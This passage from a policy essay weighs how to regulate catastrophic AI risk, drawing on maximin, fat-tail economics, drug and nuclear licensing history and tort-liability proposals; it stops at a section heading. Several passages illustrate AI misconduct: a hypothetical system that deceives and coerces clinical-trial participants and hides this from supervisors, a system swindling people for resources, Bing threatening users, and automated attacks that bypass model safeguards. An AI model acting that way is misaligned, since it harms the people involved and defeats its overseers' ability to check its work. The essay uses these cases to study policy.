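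He is right that a number inferred from a choice is not evidence about the world. But Friedman's view still has a practical use. A regulator that takes a precaution is acting as if the probability of harm were above some break-even level, which it can calculate. Suppose the bad outcome is equally likely whichever option in the table the regulator picks. With the ordinary downside, the cautious option is better on average only if the chance of a bad outcome exceeds 83%. With the catastrophic downside, it is better once the chance exceeds 1 in 1,200. Maximin leads to the same choice in both cases despite this difference. Knowing the break-even level helps the regulator because judging whether a danger is above 1 in 1,200 is much easier than estimating its probability.

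Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a rough range of probabilities, though he thinks pure uncertainty does occur with new technologies. He also points out that maximin could bankrupt a society that faced many possible catastrophes. It might spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic and have a 90% chance of happening.

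He would therefore use maximin mainly when one option's worst case is far worse, the options offer similar gains, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. He offers no formula for harder cases, although he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also warns that two favourite examples of maximin's defenders, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

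### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, reached an equally cautious conclusion while still using probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if they are very unlikely. His "dismal theorem" describes the limiting case, in which the expected loss is infinite.

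Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, and smaller chances of losing $100 billion, $1 trillion and so on. The $10 billion loss adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If each larger loss is 20 times less likely than the one a tenth of its size, the $100 billion loss adds $0.5 billion, the $1 trillion loss adds $0.25 billion, and the total never passes $2 billion. If each is only 10 times less likely, each adds another $1 billion. If each is 5 times less likely, each adds twice as much as the one before.

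| Largest loss counted | Expected loss if each tenfold larger loss is 20 times less likely | 10 times less likely | 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1.75 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1.94 billion | $5 billion | $31 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | $1.98 billion | $7 billion | $127 billion |

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss greater than *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to *x^(−a)* for large *x*. The expected loss is finite if *a* is above 1 and infinite otherwise. In the table, *a* is about 1.3, 1 and 0.7. The probability of large losses shrinks much faster under a bell curve.

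The theorem is about welfare because monetary losses cannot exceed the world's wealth. Economists often assume that welfare depends on a power of consumption, for instance that it equals −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Cutting consumption to a tenth then makes welfare ten times worse, cutting it to a hundredth makes it a hundred times worse, and losing everything is infinitely bad. By the same arithmetic as in the table, expected welfare is minus infinity if each further tenfold fall in consumption is at most ten times less likely than the one before. Society should then pay almost anything to make the tail thinner.

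Weitzman also explained why tails might be fat. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its spread from limited data, and the true spread may be wider than their estimate. An outcome five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million if they know the curve exactly, but about 1 in 350, by the standard formula, if they have to estimate it from six observations. More observations reduce this effect but never eliminate it for the most extreme outcomes.

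The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the measure of welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He calls the assumption about welfare unattractive and unrealistic in a passage that the energy blog MasterResource quotes. People's behaviour supports him, because they drive to the shops despite a tiny chance of dying on the way, which they would never do if they considered death infinitely bad. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues worked out which measures of welfare keep a cost-benefit analysis from depending so heavily on the assumed distribution, and the power form is not among them when tails are heavy.

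Capping the possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the cap. In the right-hand column of the table, raising the cap from $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion quadruples the expected loss, and no data can show where the cap belongs. For human extinction, it depends partly on whether to count people who would otherwise have been born, which is a moral question. Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about evidence than about how to do climate economics. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

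An analysis of average outcomes can miss most of what matters, but the theorem doesn't show which policy makes the tail of extreme losses thinner. If a precaution could also lead to ruin, taking it and not taking it both have an infinite expected loss, and the theorem can't rank them.

### Can anyone estimate the danger from AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI should play no part in policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by having a good forecasting record. Insurers have records of past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.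 For extinction from AI, there is no comparable past event or accepted theory.

A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

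They also cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. AI has become far more capable since 2022, but newer forecasts would be hard to justify for the same reasons.

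Matthew Tokson, a law professor, replied a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He accepts that the estimates are rough but points out that governments already act on rough estimates of pandemics and climate change. He recommends maximin because, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That figure is at the top of the range in the surveys Gan cites and well above the median for the tournament's AI experts.

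Tokson thinks forecasters can break the risk of extinction from AI into stages for which there is some evidence. The evidence is that AI already outperforms people in many fields, systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the total. This makes an estimate easier to examine but not much more precise. Someone who puts the three stages at 80%, 50% and 40% gets 16%, while someone else could cite the same history, put them at 20%, 5% and 5%, and get 0.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected animal extinctions as a guide, because such extinctions are not evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

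Tokson's use of maximin also needs Sunstein's qualification about how much a rule would sacrifice. Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Maximin gives some support to requirements of that kind, because they sacrifice little, but less to a long ban on AI development, which would sacrifice a great deal.

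The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments have a legal duty to act on catastrophic risks. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a government would still have to choose between a testing requirement, a licence and a pause.

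### The case for rules about particular uses

Like Tokson, Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty, but she reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), she argues that regulators in Europe and the United States have borrowed risk-management methods that assume the possible harms are known. Generative AI keeps adapting and operates within societies that nobody fully understands, so she expects some harms to come as a surprise whatever the rules require. She recommends rules for particular uses, along with insurance and other remedies for harm after it occurs.

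Her argument is strongest where nobody can name the harm, because a regulator can't write a specific safeguard against something it hasn't imagined. Sunstein calls this ignorance and distinguishes it from uncertainty. But people have already named the catastrophes that worry Tokson, such as losing control of an advanced system, and only their probability is unknown. Compensation and insurance also do little when a harm costs more than companies and insurers can pay.

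James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, wants regulators to evaluate each proposal separately, with evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy works. He also compares prevention, which means making rules in advance, with resilience, which means relying on markets and wealth to help a society cope with whatever happens. Broughel lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. He judges resilience better in four and thinks either approach might be better in the other four, so he makes resilience the default.

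The count proves little, because two of the four scenarios that favour resilience involve no danger, as the technology is either impossible or harmless. In the other two, Broughel assumes that prevention can't succeed. His table doesn't settle the choice for a real danger that prevention might reduce. Counting scenarios also treats them as equally important, which resembles assigning equal probabilities, a practice Sunstein considers arbitrary. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the scenario in which general AI is impossible deserves less weight than it did then.

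Broughel's warning about "Pascal's mugging" is more persuasive. In that thought experiment, a mugger claims that a disaster would be so enormous that even a minute chance of it justifies any expense. Someone who maximises expected value has no defence, because the mugger can always claim a bigger disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise object to arguments that put an almost unlimited value on all the people who might ever live. But the table of fat tails suggests that the mugging fails if claims of larger disasters become less believable faster than the disasters grow, or if there is a limit to how bad a disaster can be.

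But the warning applies only to tiny probabilities. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A critic who rejects that argument has to deny that the 0.38% means anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Which premises decide the dispute

How much the probability matters depends on the policy. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a precaution would remove a tenth of the chance that it happens.

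| Chance of disaster | Expected benefit of the precaution |
|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert) | $300 billion |
| 0.38% (median forecasting expert) | $38 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion |

A testing requirement that costs $500 million in total is worth having in every row of the table. A restriction that costs $100 billion is worth having only if the AI experts' estimates are about right. Unreliable forecasts are therefore a good reason to oppose expensive restrictions, but not cheap requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something fairly similar. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and would be useful even if the danger were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

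The assumption that the precaution removes a tenth of the danger is just as uncertain as the probability, and it matters more, because the precaution could instead increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably do so. Broughel worries that a pause would hold back careful companies while rogue states and terrorists carried on. If a restriction raised the chance of disaster by a tenth, every benefit in the table would become a loss of the same size, and the higher the estimated danger, the stronger the reason to oppose the restriction. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

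Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. The principle is a good reason to demand more evidence for measures that restrict freedom more. But it can't settle on its own whether to regulate, because a developer who builds a dangerous system also imposes a controversial judgment on people who never agreed to the risk.

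The answer also depends on whether warnings will come in time. Broughel expects early signs of trouble before any catastrophe. If he is right, waiting for evidence does little harm and lets regulators decide later, when they know more. But if the first unmistakable sign is the disaster itself, nobody could meet his demand for proof until it was too late. Even Broughel would restrict access to AI software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He would have to base that decision on tests of what the software can do, because he could not wait for an outbreak.

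## What have early and late regulation cost in practice?

There are no past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, but regulators have faced other uncertain dangers, and some of their decisions are old enough to judge. American drug approval prevented a disaster in the 1960s, but its delays have probably also caused many deaths. The records for nuclear reactors and environmental warnings are harder to interpret. In several cases, the outcome depended heavily on whether regulators learned anything in the time they took.

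### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can restrict something safe (a false alarm) or permit something dangerous (a missed danger). These terms are clearer here than the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", because a false positive in a clinical trial is a useless drug that appears to work, while for an environmental agency it is a harmless chemical that appears dangerous. Demanding more proof of safety reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

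Doctors can often identify the people an approved drug has killed, and the victims' families may sue. If a regulator delays a good heart drug by two years, thousands of people the drug would have saved may die, but nobody can identify them. Officials therefore get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

With pollution it is often the other way round. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says in its preface that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and come later. A factory owner knows what a filter costs, but people harmed by pollution, like the lung cancer patient in Shavell's example, may never learn what made them ill. AI could produce both patterns. A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice would leave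 identifiable victims, but nobody could identify the patients who died because restrictions on AI had delayed a cure.

### Drug approval

Before 1938 the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but vaccines were the only new drugs it could block before they went on sale. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A simple animal test would have revealed the danger, and in 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

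The new law soon had a much larger effect. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the American application from 1960 because she found the safety data inadequate, and reports of the defects arrived from abroad in late 1961. The FDA knows of 17 affected children in the United States, where the company had handed out tablets for trials. West Germany had roughly 5,000 affected children and about a quarter as many births as the United States, so similar sales might have harmed some 20,000 American children.

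Kelsey had not predicted birth defects. Her delay worked because other countries were already using the drug. If they had all waited too, without testing it on pregnant animals, nobody would have learned of the danger. A regulator can't count on that kind of warning for an AI system that a company releases worldwide on the same day.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let companies start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law. The episode is therefore good evidence for checking safety early, but little evidence on whether to require proof of effectiveness.

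In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 amendments cost patients. He reported that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He used the earlier pattern to predict how many there would have been without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. After counting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he put their net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

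Peltzman's comparison works only if nothing else important changed around 1962. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the FDA had built much of its system for judging effectiveness before the thalidomide crisis. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That leaves a roughly twofold fall to attribute to American regulation, which is still a large effect.

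Critics also disputed how Peltzman valued drugs. He relied heavily on sales, but doctors may keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that 1,051 of 3,443 products were ineffective, yet market forces had not removed them.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Even if faster review caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, they estimated that patients lost no more than 56,000 years. The FDA apparently learned nothing from much of the earlier delay,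 because applications were waiting for a reviewer.

Deadlines also caused problems. Carpenter and two medical researchers reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Even a careful review can miss a danger. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, slightly raised the risk of heart disease, a common illness, and the trials before approval were too small and short to detect the increase. Vioxx caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States before Merck withdrew it in 2004.

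These numbers support testing drugs for safety before sale, hiring enough reviewers and continuing to watch for harm afterwards, but not holding every drug to the same standard of proof. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, who have little time left, would do better if the FDA accepted a chance above 20% of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5%.

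### Reactor licensing

Nuclear regulators try to prevent accidents so rare that even decades of experience can't show how well they have succeeded, whereas drug regulators can at least count patients. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans.

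No American commercial reactor has melted its fuel since the accident, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a more frequent sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year. This improvement isn't all due to the NRC, because the industry set up its own inspection body after the accident and owners lose money whenever a reactor stops. The absence of meltdowns also doesn't prove much. If the true chance were 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, far above the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

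Construction costs rose steeply while the rules were tightening. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost as little as $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest. Those begun a few years later but finished before the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt, and some still under construction at the time of the accident cost as much as $11,000.

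Researchers still disagree about how much of this increase regulation caused. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only part of the reason. But sorting costs this way can't settle the dispute, because if a new rule forces a redesign and leaves hundreds of workers idle, the expense is counted as labour even though regulation caused it. Comparisons between countries don't settle it either, since costs also rose in France, where one state-owned utility built a series of similar plants, but fell in South Korea.

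Three Mile Island also doesn't explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because the decline began before the accident. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, recount that utilities had 191 reactors planned or under construction in September 1974 and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so utilities cut back on coal plants as well. They cut back more on reactors because reactors cost more to build, and earlier safety rules may have contributed to the higher cost.

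If licensing did prevent reactors, it may have caused deaths from air pollution, because many utilities burned coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. The number of any such deaths caused by licensing in the United States depends on how many more reactors utilities would have built under looser rules, which nobody knows.

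Reformers have mostly tried to make licensing faster and more predictable. A utility used to need a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could operate the plant. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence for both. The first two reactors completed under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, still started about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Builders had begun work before the design was finished, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

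A 2024 law required the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. An executive order of May 2025 gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and required it to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. NRC staff completed their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after 18 months instead of the planned 27. As with drugs, faster review should do little harm if it only shortens the wait, but if it makes reviewers miss dangers, this may not show up in the accident record for decades.

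### Alarms that proved false

People who favour early regulation often cite the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, which contains 14 case studies of missed dangers. The agency asked experts on well-known hazards to date the first warnings, describe how governments responded and work out the costs. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, and the first about ozone-damaging chemicals came in 1974. Maynard reviewed the report in a journal article, *Late lessons from early warnings*, and agreed that governments should have paid more attention to some of the warnings, but found other cases less clear.

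The report's cases were nearly all hazards that had turned out to be real, so they can show that ignoring a true warning is expensive, but not how often warnings are true. Wiener, a law professor who has compared American and European regulation, argues that general conclusions require a representative sample of cases. The agency's editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but judged none of them suitable.

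Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and scientists now had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88 the danger was real, in another third scientists still disagreed, and most of the rest involved a scare that no government had acted on or a precaution that created some other risk.

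The four false alarms were a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu. The vaccination campaign began after twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused a rare form of paralysis in about one in 100,000 of them.

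One of the government's scientific advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials never properly discussed this, apparently because they thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957, when a real pandemic arrived early, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Storing the vaccine would have prevented the injuries in 1976, but the delay could have led to many deaths if the virus had spread.

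Hansen and Tickner's numbers are too uncertain to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. If about 29 of the dangers were real and four were not, false alarms make up 12% of the settled cases. If all of the roughly 29 disputed cases also turned out to be false alarms that governments had acted on, the share would be 53%. One disputed case was the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no such link.

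In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thinks the researchers also counted too many dangers as real. Commenting on an earlier version of the review, he objected that they had treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained on the Cambridge Network website that a scare can do harm even if no government acts on it. Many parents refused the measles vaccine because of a baseless claim that it caused autism, although health agencies kept recommending it. That objection is fair, but it concerns public fear more than regulation.

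The way the 88 cases were chosen strengthens Hansen and Tickner's argument, because critics of regulation had picked them as their best examples and many still turned out to be real dangers. But a list of famous scares leaves out ordinary delays, such as a good drug reaching patients two years late. The drug evidence suggests that such delays may have caused more deaths than all four false alarms combined.

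### Could drug-style approval work for frontier AI?

Several AI researchers and at least one research institute have proposed an "FDA for AI". Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government veto. The veto gives companies a reason to run good experiments, and the experiments give the regulator evidence to judge. He thinks simply copying the FDA's system would work badly for frontier AI, for four main reasons.

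| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | One molecule | A model that others can cheaply adapt into new versions |
| A responsible company | A sponsor that applies for approval | A few large developers now, perhaps many small ones later, plus everyone who deploys the model |
| Harms that researchers can count | Known side effects, such as liver damage | Some harms that have never happened and others nobody has imagined |
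| Visible development and testing | Registered trials | Private work that a regulator may not notice |

Carpenter considers enforcement and the difficulty of counting harms the biggest obstacles. A drug trial works because researchers can give the same molecule to thousands of patients and count how many develop liver damage. A developer can also run thousands of tests on a model, but no amount of testing can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never occurred. He suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems work out in detail how things could go wrong, much as armies use war games. Like Gardiner, he warns that an imagined disaster is not enough to justify the strictest rule.

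Rejecting an AI model also protects the public less than rejecting a drug does. A rejected drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could steal and use a rejected model. An approval system for AI would therefore have to cover security during development as well as release.

Some of the conditions could improve. A regulator may be able to detect AI training by the computing power it uses, and the expense of training may keep the number of developers small. The need for approval also gives drug companies a strong reason to behave well, because most of their profit comes from new products, which the FDA must approve. AI developers should have the same incentive, since they replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs.

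Carpenter also discusses surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. For AI, the equivalent might be how easily testers can get around a model's safeguards. One automated method he cites often needed fewer than twenty attempts to do so. A good score on such a test is weaker evidence of safety than tumour shrinkage is of a drug's benefit, because cancer researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while nobody can yet check whether a model's score predicts a catastrophe.

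Carpenter would start with registration and reports of harmful incidents, then use what regulators learn to decide whether requiring approval is feasible. American drug law developed in roughly this way, from inspection in 1906 to safety checks in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. That development took more than half a century, and deaths or injuries prompted both later steps. Companies can also easily neglect promises to collect evidence after release. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed. Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, but he acknowledges that the worst harms might not be reversible.

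### Should AI rules wait for evidence?

When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that AI rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had similarly wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot sacrifices its benefits without protecting anyone.

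Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating favours inaction because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for or received money from the companies they study. Evidence from normal operation can also look reassuring until a disaster happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

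They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once used to delay regulation. That comparison has the same weakness as the 2001 case studies, because we now know that smoking and climate change are dangerous. People also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, and they would have been right to do so in 1976. Five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the signatories' claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

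Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce evidence. Without them, a company may even avoid writing down a danger, since someone could later use its emails to sue it.

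This narrows the dispute considerably, because the seventeen signatories asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies and also favoured registration and incident reporting. They did not say whether governments should make these compulsory. Those who accept the distinction may still disagree about whether companies would supply the information voluntarily. The Bing case suggests that they often would not.

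The argument's main weakness is its assumption that process rules are cheap. Casper and colleagues say that accidentally making a company register a model has a practically negligible cost, which is reasonable for a form. The claim is less obviously true of independent risk assessments, which are also on their list of fifteen measures. Carpenter notes that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not the FDA's decision. Lawmakers could reasonably demand registration and incident reports now, but they should want some evidence that an expensive assessment reveals something useful before they require it of everyone.

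Better information sometimes arrives too late to be useful. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve little once they know more. That is a good argument for preparing early, but the officials who ordered the 1976 vaccinations reasoned in much the same way. Reporting rules can help a government recognise a danger sooner, but if the first clear sign would be the disaster itself, the government has to decide on substantive limits with the evidence it has.

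## Can liability be redesigned to reach catastrophic AI risks?

Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a large enough disaster may leave no company able to pay and no working court to order payment. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer should have to pay for the catastrophe it risked. This could extend liability to much larger dangers than it can handle now, provided that smaller accidents come first and somebody can pay for the risks they reveal.

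### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants three changes to tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages. The first is strict liability for frontier AI, because negligence is hard to prove if nobody knows what precaution would have made the system safe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

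Weil's second change would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a system fails in a way that reveals an uninsurable risk, meaning a possible harm too large for the company or any insurer to cover. The third would make liability insurance compulsory, with more cover for more dangerous systems.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or an expected loss of $1 billion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. If the developer can also expect ten lawsuits over smaller accidents with the same underlying cause, and each carries $100 million in extra damages, it expects to pay $1 billion in extra damages, which equals the expected loss it imposes on others. A precaution that halved the danger would also halve the extra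 damages, so the developer would gain by spending up to $500 million on it.

Not every accident says as much about the larger danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore gives a formula for each claimant's share:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*.

*N* is the expected uninsurable loss, *CP* is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total compensation expected for all related injuries. *EP* measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *EA* is the average *EP* across all the injuries. *EP* would be 1 if a precaution that halved the chance of the injury also halved the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. If there are ten identical cases, each claimant gets a tenth of *N*.

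Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. That amount is split among the participants, so each receives an extra $20 million.

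This example charges the developer for the whole risk in one lawsuit, which is right only if the developer could expect one such lawsuit. If the problem had only a one in ten chance of surfacing in this limited way, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct for that, the court would have to award each participant $200 million.

American courts can't do any of this under current law. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. He believes state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement but doubts that they will, since Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar case decades ago without success. He has more hope for legislation,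 which could also establish what companies would owe before the first accident happens.

### If no warning comes

Weil's scheme needs very few warning accidents, perhaps none, as long as developers expect them. He gives reasons to expect some. A system whose only goal is to finish a clinical trial might have no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. A more ambitious one might swindle people to build up resources, then fail when somebody shuts it down. But he concedes that developers will take too much risk if they can be confident that no such case will arise.

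The rarer the warning, the larger the award has to be, and this brings back the judgment-proof problem. The company in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and it could halve that chance for $1 billion. The table is based on the assumptions that a court sets the award high enough to cover the whole expected loss on average, and that the precaution doesn't change the chance of a warning.

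| Chance of a warning case | Award without the precaution | Award with the precaution | What the precaution saves the company on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 30% | $33 billion | $17 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

The company gains from the precaution if the chance of a warning is above about 30%. At 10%, it would go bankrupt with or without the precaution, so it has no financial reason to take it. Weil's scheme is still a large improvement when warnings are likely. If a warning were certain, a company would need only $6 billion in assets to have enough reason to act, compared with about $200 billion under ordinary strict liability. But for a $10 trillion disaster, even a certain warning would not be enough, because the company could pay neither the $100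 billion award nor the $50 billion one.

### What a jury would have to estimate

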